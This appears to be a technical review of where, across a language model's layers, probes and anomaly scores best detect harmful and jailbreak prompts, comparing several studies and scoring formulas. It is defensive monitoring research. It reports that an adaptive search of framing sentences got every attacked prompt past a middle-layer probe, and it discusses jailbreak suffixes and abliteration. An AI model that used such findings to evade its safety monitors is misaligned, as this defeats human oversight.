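A classifier can separate harmful from benign prompts by topic alone, for example when one set is about weapons and the other about cooking. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested for this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of whether different safeguards fail on the same attacks. Two of their seven safeguards were linear probes on Vicuna 7B, one at layer 8 and one at layer 16 of 32. They set each probe's threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions.

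The harmful requests and the harmless prompts on matching topics both came from JailbreakBench. Each probe was also tested on how well it separated two collections of harmless prompts. A probe that detects only harm should score about 0.5 on that test.

| Measurement | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against matching harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |
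| Plain harmful requests blocked | 21% | 89% |
| The same requests with a ready-made suffix blocked | 0% | 22% |
| Matching harmless prompts blocked | 7% | 26% |
| Harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals blocked | 1% | 15% |

The layer-8 probe separated the two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it is largely a topic detector. The layer-16 probe did detect harm, but it also separated the two harmless collections with a score of 0.792, so it was responding to where a prompt came from as well. As a result, a threshold meant to block 1% of harmless prompts caught 89% of the benchmark's harmful prompts but also blocked 26% of its harmless ones.

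Different benign prompts probably explain much of the gap between the layer-8 result and the early-layer accuracy of more than 95% that Zhou and colleagues found. Early layers may be enough to tell a request for malware from a request for holiday tips, but telling it from a question about removing malware is harder. Nikolenko and colleagues had the same problem with the same harmless prompts, and their entropy measure did worse than chance.

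The layer-8 result also casts doubt on EEG-Defender's high early-layer accuracy, because both studies used Vicuna. At layer 8, EEG-Defender's classifiers recognised more than 80% of successful jailbreaks, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe blocked none of the requests with the ready-made suffix. The attacks and training prompts were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The threshold may be the larger difference, because a probe that is allowed to block only 1% of general instructions needs a much stricter threshold than a classifier that assigns each prompt to the nearer of two averages.

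The middle-layer probe failed against an attacker who knew about it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a search that put combinations of fluent framing sentences in front of each request and favoured combinations that the probe let through. On Vicuna, the layer-16 probe blocked none of the resulting 300 prompts. These prompts scored on average 66.4 points lower than the plain requests, and the highest score was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2.

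On Llama 2 7B, a probe at the same depth added almost nothing. It seemed to do better because the search found no way past it for about half of the attacked prompts. But without the probe, the attack had succeeded on only one of those prompts.

The study compared only two depths, so it shows that halfway through the model is better than a quarter of the way through, but not whether layer 24 would be better still.

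### Flat profiles and the Qwen2.5 valley

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* provides the most detailed evidence against the idea that middle layers are special. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction at every layer of 12 small models and tested each direction on plain harmful requests. The models were the base, chat and abliterated versions of four model families. The detector max-pooled over the tokens of the bare request, without a chat template.

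In the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, the AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards and stayed near its maximum through the last layer. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the choice of layer hardly affects the main results for these models. The middle layers were the worst in all three Qwen2.5 models, where the AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 of 24 and recovered only near the output.

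The information was still there in the Qwen2.5 valley. Llorente-Saguer also tested a supervised detector that scores a prompt by the angle between its vector and a direction, ignoring the vector's length. Its AUROC stayed above 0.95 from layer 2 to layer 20. The layers with the best validation results in the four chat models show that the valley also depends on the reading point. The relative depth is in brackets.

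| Chat model (layers) | Bare request, max pooling | Bare request, last token | With template, max pooling | With template, final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (24) | 22 (0.92) | 14 (0.58) | 20 (0.83) | 12 (0.50) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B (24) | 22 (0.92) | 16 (0.67) | 18 (0.75) | 18 (0.75) |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16) | 5 (0.31) | 6 (0.38) | 7 (0.44) | 11 (0.69) |
| Gemma 3 1B (26) | 19 (0.73) | 16 (0.62) | 15 (0.58) | 15 (0.58) |

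For Qwen2.5, the last token worked best at layers 12 and 14, both inside the valley, where its AUROC was 0.991 with the template and 0.977 without it. Max pooling at layer 12 also reached 0.929 with the template. The middle-layer collapse is thus specific to the combination of max pooling, a prompt without the template, and a score that depends on vector length.

In the table, the layer selected with either last-token method lies between 0.38 and 0.75 of the model's depth in every model. With max pooling on bare requests, the range is 0.31 to 0.92, and the selected layer is in the middle third for only two of the 12 models (the base versions of Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2, at 0.42 and 0.38). The usual finding about middle layers therefore fits detectors that read the last token much better than detectors that take the maximum over all tokens.

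The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Llorente-Saguer chose each layer using only 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts, which is too few to rank layers reliably when many are nearly perfect. In a 16-layer model, a shift of one layer also changes the relative depth by about 0.06.

When detecting harmful requests, the choice of layer may matter at low false-alarm rates even if AUROC is nearly flat across layers. For the Qwen3.5 chat model, Llorente-Saguer used validation prompts to select layer 22, near the output, where a difference-of-averages direction gave an AUROC of 0.964 and a TPR of 0.642 at 1% FPR. A separate test took the direction from the base model at layer 10, a relative depth of 0.42, and applied it to the chat model at the same layer. It reached an AUROC of 0.988 and a TPR of 0.815. TPR might therefore favour the middle layers more clearly than AUROC does, but the study plots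 only AUROC by layer.

### Detectors that work near the output

Several detectors have worked best in the last layers, as with GPT-J and the NeuroBreak probes. Han and colleagues predicted harmful replies best from the last few layers. Nikolenko and colleagues found that the average entropy of a prompt was a weak measure on Llama-3.1-8B at a relative depth of 0.69 but worked much better at the last layer.

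Plain harmful requests are still easy to recognise at the final layer. In the 60-prompt experiment by Zhao, Dou and Huang, a straight line could separate plain harmful from benign prompts there, even after they had reduced the vectors to their main directions of variation. The successful jailbreaks lay between the two groups, except in Llama 2, where they were scattered across the whole space. A detector trained only on plain requests has no good way to classify these jailbreaks.

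Classifiers trained on jailbreak prompts may work better in late layers. For GPT-J, such classifiers did very well at the last layer, so jailbreaks can differ from benign prompts near the output even if they no longer resemble plain harmful requests. But GPT-J has had no safety training and doesn't refuse as a chat model does, so it is a poor guide to how accepted jailbreaks look in the late layers of Llama or Vicuna. An experiment that trained probes on accepted jailbreaks at every layer of a chat model, with harmless requests in the same templates as the benign examples, would be more informative than any of the studies here.

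### How common the middle-layer result is

The table below collects the results by depth. A range in the last column covers several models or several good layers. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model or the token position behind their probe accuracies, so their row has dashes.

| Study | Model (layers) | Position read | Prompts | Detector | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Five families (32–80) | Last token | Plain | Simple classifiers | Anywhere after the first few layers |
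| Zhou and colleagues | Ten chat models (32–80) | Last token | Jailbreaks and plain | Simple classifiers trained on both | 0.06–0.16, the deepest tested |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32) | Final template token | Plain | None; angles and scaled weights | 0.19–0.44 |
| Li and colleagues | Phi-3-mini (32) | Final template token | Plain | None; angles and scaled weights | 0.34–0.47 |
| Zhao, Dou and Huang | Vicuna, Llama 2 (32) | Last token | Accepted jailbreaks | Classifiers trained on refused and benign prompts | Up to 0.38 |
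| Zhang and colleagues | — | — | Jailbreaks | Linear probe | Later layers |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | GPT-J (28) | All tokens | Jailbreaks | Patterns in the layer output | 0.96 |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Mamba-2 (64) | All tokens | Jailbreaks | Patterns in the mixer output | 0.50 |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Mamba-2 (64) | All tokens | Jailbreaks | Patterns in the block output | 0.97 |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Vicuna 7B (32) | The prompt's hidden states | Plain | Linear probe | 0.50, against 0.25 |
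| Llorente-Saguer | 12 small models (16–26) | Maximum over tokens, no template | Plain | Supervised direction | 0.31–0.92 |
| Llorente-Saguer | Four small chat models (16–26) | Last token, no template | Plain | Supervised direction | 0.38–0.67 |
| Llorente-Saguer | Four small chat models (16–26) | Final template token | Plain | Supervised direction | 0.50–0.75 |

Supervised probes that read one token near the end of a plain request often work best in the middle layers. Llorente-Saguer's last-token layers are mostly in the middle third, the layer-16 probe on Vicuna easily outperformed the layer-8 probe, and Arditi and colleagues selected most of their refusal directions from around the middle. Even for these probes, the advantage over later layers may be small. Neither the Vicuna comparison nor the search by Arditi and colleagues included the last fifth of the layers, and the classifiers of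 Zhou and colleagues were accurate at almost every layer.

The evidence for jailbreak prompts is thinner and less consistent. Results from EEG-Defender support early and lower-middle layers, while those from NeuroBreak and GPT-J support late ones. Detection clearly peaks in the middle layers only for the mixer of Mamba-2, a model without attention. Detectors trained on refused requests and those trained on attacks gave opposite results, so the training prompts seem to affect which layer works best at least as much as the model does. None of the jailbreak studies reports the TPR at 1% FPR for each layer, which a developer would need to choose between layer 12 and layer 20.

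The middle layers have no clear advantage for detectors that pool over all tokens. The best relative depth for max pooling ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 across Llorente-Saguer's models, and the tensor method did best at the last layer of GPT-J and halfway through Mamba-2. Developers who switch from the last token to a pooled score should search the layers again, since the best layer for one can be among the worst for the other, as in Qwen2.5.

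## Why middle layers often work best

Any explanation must account for why both early and late layers do worse than middle ones, so there is probably more than one cause, and researchers have proposed several. The easy prompts in most studies and the practice of reporting the best of many layers may also exaggerate the middle layers' advantage.

### The final template token is the same in every prompt

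The final template token doesn't depend on what the user typed, so before the first layer its vector is the same whether the user requests a bomb recipe or a cake recipe. Li and colleagues ask how the same starting vector can lead to a refusal in one case and an answer in the other. Only attention can make the vectors differ, by bringing in information from the user's tokens.

In the first layer, attention gives the final template token a weighted sum of the fixed vocabulary vectors for the user's words. That sum contains a good deal of information about which words the prompt uses but little about how they fit together, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would produce nearly the same sum. In later layers, each word's vector has absorbed some of its context, and attention can pass that context to the final token too.

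The accuracy of a detector that reads this token should therefore start at chance and improve over the next few layers, which matches the results of Zhou and colleagues. The table shows how accurately their linear classifier sorts prompts into normal, plain harmful and jailbreak, where chance is one-third.

| Chat model (layers) | Before layer 1 | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
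| Llama 2 7B (32) | 0.313 | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (32) | 0.313 | 0.318 | 0.613 | 0.831 | 0.960 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 0.313 | 0.722 | 0.767 | 0.822 | 0.902 |

Mistral's vectors were still useless to the linear classifier after one layer, but the poor results didn't last long in any model. With Llama 3 70B, the classifier reached 0.971 after six of the model's 80 layers. The identical starting vector can explain poor results in the first few layers at this position, but not why layer 16 of 32 would beat layer 8.

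Detectors that pool over the user's words shouldn't have this early weakness, because "bomb" and "cake" have different vectors from the start. Llorente-Saguer found that max-pooled readings were already strong in the early layers of three model families. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose readings were weak from layer 2 to layer 20, and an identical starting vector can't explain that either.

Llorente-Saguer's last-token results suggest that middle layers work best more because the model needs to collect evidence from other tokens than because the final template token starts out identical in every prompt. The last word of a bare request varies from prompt to prompt, yet the best layers for reading it were still at relative depths of 0.38 to 0.67. In two of the four chat models, they were later than the best layers for the final template token.

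### When the evidence reaches the template tokens

Kumar and Ahuja provide evidence on how many layers this collection takes, because the changes that restore refusal fall on different tokens at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, most changes fell on the user's text at layer 3, and there was no strong preference at layer 7. At layer 15, most fell on template tokens, and the rest were mostly on punctuation in the user's text. Gemma 2 2B gave similar results at layers 5, 10 and 15.

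Part of this shift follows from the model's architecture. A change to a word in the request affects the reply only if a later attention step carries it to the last token, and each layer leaves fewer of these steps. After the final layer, a change anywhere except the last token has no effect on the next word. But at layer 15, Llama still has half its layers left, so the preference for template tokens suggests that much of the relevant information had already reached those tokens.

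The way Kumar and Ahuja matched tokens may also have favoured the template. The template tokens of the jailbreak and the plain request correspond one to one, but the jailbreak's text is usually longer, so they repeated the plain request's vectors to fill the gap. This made replacements in the user's text a poorer fit. They tried other ways of matching tokens and found no significant differences, so this is a smaller worry.

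The depth at which a few changes are enough also varies between models. In Llama, repairs at layer 7 restored the opening word of the refusal in every jailbreak tested. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the method succeeded only from about layer 36, with nine changes on average. A detector that reads one token may work only after the model has concentrated the evidence in a few vectors, which may happen a quarter of the way through one model and past the halfway point in another.

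### Words first, meaning later

Early layers may represent mainly the words of a prompt, while later layers represent what the words mean together. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* by training small classifiers on the last-token vectors from every layer of five 32-layer base models. Two tasks concerned surface features of a sentence, namely its length and whether it contained a particular word. Three others were to detect faulty grammar, an incoherent sentence, or two events in an implausible order.

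The classifiers' accuracy on sentence length fell with depth, steeply from around layer 6 or 7 in most of the models. Their accuracy on grammar and meaning rose to its maximum between roughly layer 7 and layer 20, then stayed about the same. In OPT, one of the five models, these changes came later, at around layers 17 to 23. Cheng and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect toxic online comments, the task closest to detecting harmful prompts. In each of OPT, Llama and Pythia, its accuracy levelled off over the same range of layers as accuracy on the grammar and meaning tasks.

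If this account is right, an early-layer probe should do well when harmful and benign prompts use different words and badly when they share a topic and vocabulary. The performance gap between Alotaibi and Ahmed's layer-8 and layer-16 probes on prompts with matching topics is consistent with this prediction.

Llorente-Saguer's early max-pooled readings look like a counterexample, because their AUROCs were above 0.92 even though a third of the benign test prompts were dangerous-sounding questions from XSTest. If an early layer separated the harmful prompts perfectly from the 500 Alpaca prompts but only at chance from the 250 XSTest prompts, its AUROC would be (500 × 1 + 250 × 0.5) / 750 = 0.83. An AUROC above 0.92 requires at least 0.76 on the XSTest prompts, so the early layers can't have been responding only to dangerous words.

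They may have been responding to sentence form. XSTest prompts are mostly questions, while many of the harmful prompts are commands to write or develop something. Llorente-Saguer stripped the closing punctuation, but that doesn't remove this difference. Harmless commands that use the same verbs and nouns as the harmful ones would make a better test.

Other work also suggests that the early layers contribute to refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that the first two layers after the initial one mostly encode grammar, and that harmful prompts grow steadily more similar to the refusal direction up to the middle layer from which they took it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from chat models until the models answered plain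 harmful requests. The layers most often critical were 4 to 6 in Llama 2 7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral 7B. Li and colleagues found a mostly later range, 6 to 14, for Llama 2 by scaling weights. Both results are compatible with detection in the middle layers, because a detector can read a later layer than the ones that matter for refusal.

The way a model assembles meaning can therefore explain why detection improves up to the middle layers, but not why it would get worse in later ones, since accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments stayed high after rising.

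### Late layers turn towards the reply

The late layers at the last token position prepare the first word of the reply, so they should group prompts by how the reply will begin. A jailbreak that the model complies with would then end up near the benign prompts, even though its content is harmful.

Zhou and colleagues' logit lens results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B fit this account. In layers 16 to 24, the predicted words mostly had positive associations for normal prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts. The last layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The base model gave neutral words such as "answer" for both kinds of prompt. For jailbreak prompts, the chat model's middle-layer words were ambiguous.

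Zhou and colleagues also replaced the last position's vector at layer 23 with the vector from a request to learn photo editing, and the model's predictions moved towards an affirmative reply. The remaining layers could still attend to the original request, but they didn't restore the refusal. At layer 23, the last position seems to have held most of the information that determined how the reply would begin.

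Li and colleagues found that the vectors of two harmful questions stayed very similar across the layers. They link this to refusals starting in the same way. Their questions were plain, so the result applies to refused prompts, not to jailbreaks the model accepted.

Zhao, Li and colleagues looked at accepted jailbreaks directly. For each layer they compared the score that the logit lens gives to the first word of the harmful reply with the highest score of any word:

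*T* = score of the compliant word / highest score of any word

If a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model's response starts with "Sure", then *T* is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. *T* was high in several of the last layers of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and Zhao, Li and colleagues chose to correct layers 29 to 31 of both models. Other layers still gave refusal words a fairly high probability. A successful attack may therefore change what the last layers predict without removing every sign of refusal from earlier layers.

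EEG-Defender found that accepted jailbreaks drift towards benign prompts, which is the most direct evidence for this account. Some drift is unavoidable in the last layers, so the more useful finding is that it was already visible by layer 12 of 32.

The drift doesn't necessarily erase the evidence of harm. Suppose a late-layer vector has a harm component, which is 3 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones, and a reply component, which is +10 when the model will refuse and −10 when it will answer. In a training set of plain requests, refused harmful prompts are at (3, 10) and benign prompts are at (0, −10). A probe that uses the difference between them, (3, 20), as its direction relies mainly on the reply. An accepted jailbreak at (3, −10) scores 3 × 3 − 20 × 10 = −191, compared with −200 for a benign prompt and 209 for a refused one, so the probe would almost certainly miss it. A probe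 trained on accepted jailbreaks and benign prompts would find the direction (3, 0) and could separate them.

This would explain why plain harmful requests remain easy to detect in the last layers while accepted jailbreaks do not, and why detectors trained on jailbreaks can do well late in a model. Pooling over the user's words should reduce the problem, because at most of those positions the model is predicting the next word of the prompt, not the reply. Llorente-Saguer's max-pooled readings often did best near the output, but the test contained no jailbreak prompts, so it can't confirm that pooling helps detect them.

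### Intrinsic dimension across layers

Middle layers also give useful vectors for tasks unrelated to safety. *Does Representation Matter* (2024) tested vectors from three models on a benchmark of tasks such as classification and clustering. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by at least 2% on average. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports average gains of 2% to 16%, with the best layer often around mid-depth. It suggests that these layers have discarded low-level noise but kept enough information about the text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises a study in which a model's vectors for different languages grew more alike until about three-quarters of its depth and then diverged, which may mean that the last layers return to the words of a particular language.

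One geometric explanation for this pattern uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to approximately locate any vector in a set. A bent wire in a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. The vectors in Cheng and colleagues' models have 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension is in the tens.

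Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring vectors. For each vector *i* they measured the distance *r*₁ to its nearest neighbour and *r*₂ to the next nearest. When a set has many dimensions, these two distances are usually almost equal. If the vectors are spread evenly around each point, the estimate for *N* vectors is

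*d* = *N* / Σ ln(*r*₂ / *r*₁)

If the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, *d* is about 20, and if it is about 22% farther, *d* is about 5. Cheng and colleagues used a version that also compares more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

Both groups found a peak in the dimension, but they disagree about which layers hold the useful information. Valeriani and colleagues studied protein and image models and averaged the vectors over all tokens. In the protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the model. The nearest neighbours of a protein or image were most often of its own kind in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. In the language models of Cheng and colleagues, the peak ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, except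 in OPT, and the classifiers were most accurate on meaning during the peak.

Cheng and colleagues think the disagreement may come partly from the different methods. They read the last token and trained classifiers, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the tokens and compared neighbours. The choice of method matters for detection because a classifier can pick out one useful direction among many, so it may work well where the dimension peaks. A method that compares distances uses all the directions at once and may work better after the dimension has fallen.

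Whether a peak helps or hurts an anomaly score depends on what causes it. Suppose benign vectors vary independently in *d* directions with a standard deviation of σ in each. Harmful vectors vary in the same way but also lie a distance δ away in a direction that benign vectors don't use. The squared distance from the benign average is then δ² larger for a harmful prompt, and its standard deviation among benign prompts is σ²√(2*d*). The separation in standard deviations is

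δ² / (σ²√(2*d*))

With σ = 1 and δ = 3, the separation is 2.4 for *d* = 7 and 1.1 for *d* = 32. Extra dimensions that add variation therefore reduce the separation.

If the same total variation *d*σ² is spread over more directions, the result reverses. With a total of 32 and the same δ, the separation is 0.5 for *d* = 7 and 1.1 for *d* = 32. The estimated dimension can't show whether the total variation is fixed, because doubling every distance leaves the ratio *r*₂/*r*₁ unchanged. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't measure bending. A wire coiled through a room has a dimension of 1, but its points can lie far from their average in every direction.

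Developers therefore can't use intrinsic dimension alone to choose a layer for a distance score. Valeriani and colleagues' results give some reason to expect better neighbour comparisons after the peak, but they come from proteins and images. None of these studies measured both the intrinsic dimension of harmful and benign prompts and the performance of an anomaly score.

### Easy prompts and the choice of the best layer

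The general results compare some intermediate layer with the final one, which favors the intermediate layers. If the scores of a model's 24 layers differed only by independent noise, at least one of the first 23 would beat the last 96% of the time. Noise can hardly account for an average gain of 16%, but it could contribute to a gain of 2%.

Noise alone wouldn't favor the middle layers, however. If every layer were equally good, each would be equally likely to come out best. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search, which makes a middle layer more likely to win by chance. Even with that exclusion, chance would put only about five of their 13 refusal directions at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.7, and they found nine there. Selecting the best layer can make the middle layers' advantage look larger and more regular than it is, but probably doesn't create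 it.

When the data are easy, almost every layer separates the prompts nearly perfectly, as in Llorente-Saguer's flat curves for max pooling. A study that reports only the best layer would then appear to find a special depth, even though many layers work about equally well.

### Does the signal need safety training?

If safety training created the evidence of harm, the middle-layer pattern might be a product of that training. Llorente-Saguer tests this by comparing base, chat and abliterated models. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR, for the stronger of two ways of fitting a direction, with max pooling on bare plain requests.

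| Family | Base | Chat | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.987 / 0.836 | 0.988 / 0.834 | 0.981 / 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.987 / 0.840 | 0.979 / 0.794 | 0.974 / 0.754 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.980 / 0.819 | 0.988 / 0.857 | 0.991 / 0.894 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.970 / 0.713 | 0.981 / 0.766 | 0.980 / 0.742 |

The base models did about as well as the chat models, so detecting plain harmful requests in this way doesn't require safety training. Abliteration lowered AUROC only slightly, by at most 0.007 in the table, which is somewhat more than the 0.003 that Llorente-Saguer gives in summary. The TPR fell more in Qwen2.5, but the confidence intervals are wide.

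Safety and instruction training can still change the signal's direction without removing it. Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from each base model to its chat version. In three families, the two models' own directions were 17° to 39° apart, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.010. In Gemma 3, the directions were 73° apart, and the base model's direction gave a TPR of only 0.175 on the chat model, compared with 0.751 for the chat model's own direction at the same layer.

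At the last position, safety training probably enlarges a difference that already exists, mostly from the early-middle layers onwards. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers worked on base models too, while Li and colleagues found a visible gap between the angles only in chat models. Li and colleagues put every question into the same plain-text template, ending in "### Response:", so the final token was identical for base and chat models. A supervised probe may hardly need the larger difference, but an anomaly score that compares whole vectors might depend on it.

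### How well each explanation holds up

The best-supported explanation is that a single token must collect information and the model builds up meaning over several layers. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers start at chance, the relative performance on Cheng and colleagues' surface and meaning tasks reverses with depth, and the positions where changes restore refusal move towards the template tokens. The token's starting vector, which is the same for every prompt, is part of this process, but its effect seems to end within a few layers.

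The best explanation for a decline after the middle layers is that later layers shift towards representing the reply, though this applies to accepted jailbreaks read at the last position. The evidence is good but indirect, because the studies that show this shift don't report a detector's true-positive rate at a fixed false-alarm rate for each layer. The peak in intrinsic dimension occurs at about the right depth to fit the detection results, but it could be a side effect of the model assembling meaning, and it could either raise or lower distance scores. Selecting layers on easy data probably exaggerates the advantage of the middle layers. The signal itself doesn't depend on safety training.

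An experiment with abliterated models could test whether detection declines in late layers because these layers shift towards representing the reply or because they lose information in general. Abliterated models answer many plain harmful requests that the original chat models refuse, so researchers could compare the same prompts with and without a refusal. They would train probes on refused and benign prompts in the chat model, reading the final template token at every layer, and then test how close the answered requests lie to benign prompts in the abliterated model. If the shift towards the reply causes the decline, the answered requests should move towards the benign ones mainly in the late layers. If late layers simply lose information about harm, both models should show the decline. Abliteration also directly removes part of the signal at this token, so the experiment should include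 models fine-tuned to comply.

A second comparison could test the early layers by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that uses nearly the same words and sentence form, then measuring the final template token and the max-pooled user tokens at each layer. If early layers do poorly only because the final token starts as the same vector in every prompt, max pooling should separate harmful from harmless requests even in the first layers. If the model has to work out the request's meaning first, both measurements should be weak early, and both should improve later in OPT than in the other models.

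## How the anomaly score changes the best layer and position

Most of the evidence for middle layers comes from supervised probes. An anomaly score is not trained on labels, so the choice of formula determines in advance which differences between vectors count. Two formulas applied to the same vectors can work best at different layers, and at a given layer one may work well while the other is close to chance.

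### Five formulas

Let *x* be a new prompt's activation at the reading point and *μ* the average activation of the benign prompts there. Let Σ be the benign covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the vector varies and how the entries vary together. Five scores are common:

- Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance from the benign average: *s* = ‖*x* − *μ*‖.
- Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors: *s* = 1 − (*x* · *μ*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*μ*‖).
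- Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation in units of the benign spread in the same direction: *s* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].
- The subspace residual is the part of the deviation that remains after removing the directions in which benign prompts vary most: *s* = ‖(*x* − *μ*) − *PP*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*)‖, where the columns of *P* are those directions.
- The angular score takes the angle to a fixed direction *c* of length one, *θ* = arccos(*x* · *c* / ‖*x*‖), and compares it with the benign angles: *s* = ((*θ* − *μ*_θ) / *σ*_θ)², where *μ*_θ and *σ*_θ are their average and standard deviation.

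Suppose vectors have only two entries and the benign average is (10, 0). Benign prompts have a standard deviation of 3 in the first entry and 0.5 in the second. Prompt A has the vector (16, 0) and prompt B has (10, 3).

| Score | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 6 | 3 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.042 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 6 |
| Residual after removing the first direction | 0 | 3 |
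| Angle to the first direction, in radians | 0 | 0.29 |

Only Euclidean distance ranks A as the more unusual prompt. Its ranking is more useful if harm appears in directions where benign prompts already vary a lot, while the other four scores are better if harm appears in directions where benign prompts hardly vary.

### Vector length, dominant directions and 200 prompts

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so vectors tend to get longer with depth. Suppose the average length is 20 at one layer and 200 at a much later one. A change of 5% of the average length then gives a Euclidean distance of 1 at the early layer and 10 at the late one, so a threshold set at one layer doesn't carry over to the other. Vector length also varies between prompts at the same layer. At the late layer, a vector that points the same way as the benign average but is 10% longer has a Euclidean distance of 20 and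 a cosine distance of 0.

The choice of anomaly score can change which layers look usable. In the middle layers of the Qwen2.5 models, only the supervised score that ignored length stayed accurate under max pooling.

A few directions often account for most of the variation among benign prompts, and they dominate a Euclidean score. Suppose the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 50 others. The squared distance of a benign prompt then averages 150, with a standard deviation of about 142. If a harmful prompt is shifted by 5 in one of the low-variance directions, the shift adds 25 to its squared distance, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to a variance of 1, so the squared distance averages 51 with a standard deviation of about 10, and the same shift equals about 2.5 standard deviations.

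Σ is hard to estimate. A vector with 4,096 entries has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct values, but 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,897 is exactly zero, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. Any new prompt, harmless or not, that differed from the mean in one of those directions would seem infinitely far from it.

Developers have a few ways around this. They can estimate only the 4,096 separate variances and ignore how the entries vary together, which gives the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. They can also shrink the estimate towards a simple one:

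Σ_shrunk = (1 − *λ*) *S* + *λmI*

Here *S* is the covariance measured on the benign prompts, *m* is its average variance, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes a suitable *λ* from the data. With *m* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, a direction with no measured variation gets a variance of 0.1, so a deviation of 1 counts as about 3.2 standard deviations instead of infinitely many. The third option is to reduce each vector to a few numbers before estimating anything.

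Having too few prompts also affects the subspace residual. If *P* contains all 199 directions, the 200 benign prompts used to fit it have a residual of zero, but a new benign prompt does not. The threshold must therefore be set on benign prompts that were not used in the fit.

### Why the benign reference needs the same reading point

The benign average differs at every layer and token position, so the reference and the new prompts have to come from the same layer and position. Suppose a developer takes the reference from the last instruction token but reads new prompts at the final template token, and the averages at these positions are 30 apart. Ignoring other variation, a benign prompt has a Euclidean distance of 30 from the reference, while a harmful prompt shifted by 3 in a perpendicular direction has a distance of √(30² + 3²), or about 30.15. With the correct reference, the distances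 would be 0 and 3.

The rest of the prompt and the kind of traffic have to match as well. A different system message or a missing chat template can move all the vectors. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, Min, Pham and Sun found that a reference built from general instructions did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code. Developers would have to rebuild the reference for each application and after fine-tuning, which can also move the vectors.

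### LatentBiopsy

LatentBiopsy, the detector that Llorente-Saguer proposed in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* in March 2026, uses the angular score. Its direction *c* is the leading principal component of the last-token vectors of 200 Alpaca prompts, the direction along which they vary most. It fits a normal distribution to the angles between these vectors and *c*, and scores a new prompt by how improbable its angle is:

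*s* = ½((*θ* − *μ*_θ) / *σ*_θ)² + ln(*σ*_θ √(2π))

The second term is the same for every prompt, so the ranking depends only on the squared deviation. The method needs few benign prompts because it estimates only one direction, one average and one spread. The AUROC was above 0.90 at nearly all layers with about 100 prompts, and typically above 0.85 in late layers with 10 to 20.

Llorente-Saguer tested the detector on the base, chat and abliterated versions of two small 24-layer models. The harmful test prompts were the 520 from AdvBench, and the benign ones were 520 further Alpaca prompts. The table gives average angles in radians, with the standard deviation in brackets.

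| Model | Layer | Benign angle | Harmful angle | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, base | 20 | 1.161 (0.272) | 1.811 (0.034) | 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, chat | 20 | 1.178 (0.267) | 1.801 (0.030) | 0.950 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, abliterated | 20 | 1.175 (0.267) | 1.802 (0.031) | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, base | 20 | 1.819 (0.188) | 1.357 (0.034) | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, chat | 20 | 1.764 (0.183) | 1.316 (0.035) | 0.942 |
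| Qwen2.5 0.5B, abliterated | 10 | 1.904 (0.250) | 1.301 (0.052) | 0.937 |

The detector also separated harmful prompts from the 250 dangerous-sounding but harmless prompts in XSTest with an AUROC of 1.000, in every model and at every layer. The best version with two to four principal components had an AUROC 0.033 to 0.063 lower than the version with one. Cosine distance from the benign average was worse than the angular score by 0.031 to 0.050 on the Qwen3.5 models, but within 0.009 of it on the Qwen2.5 models.

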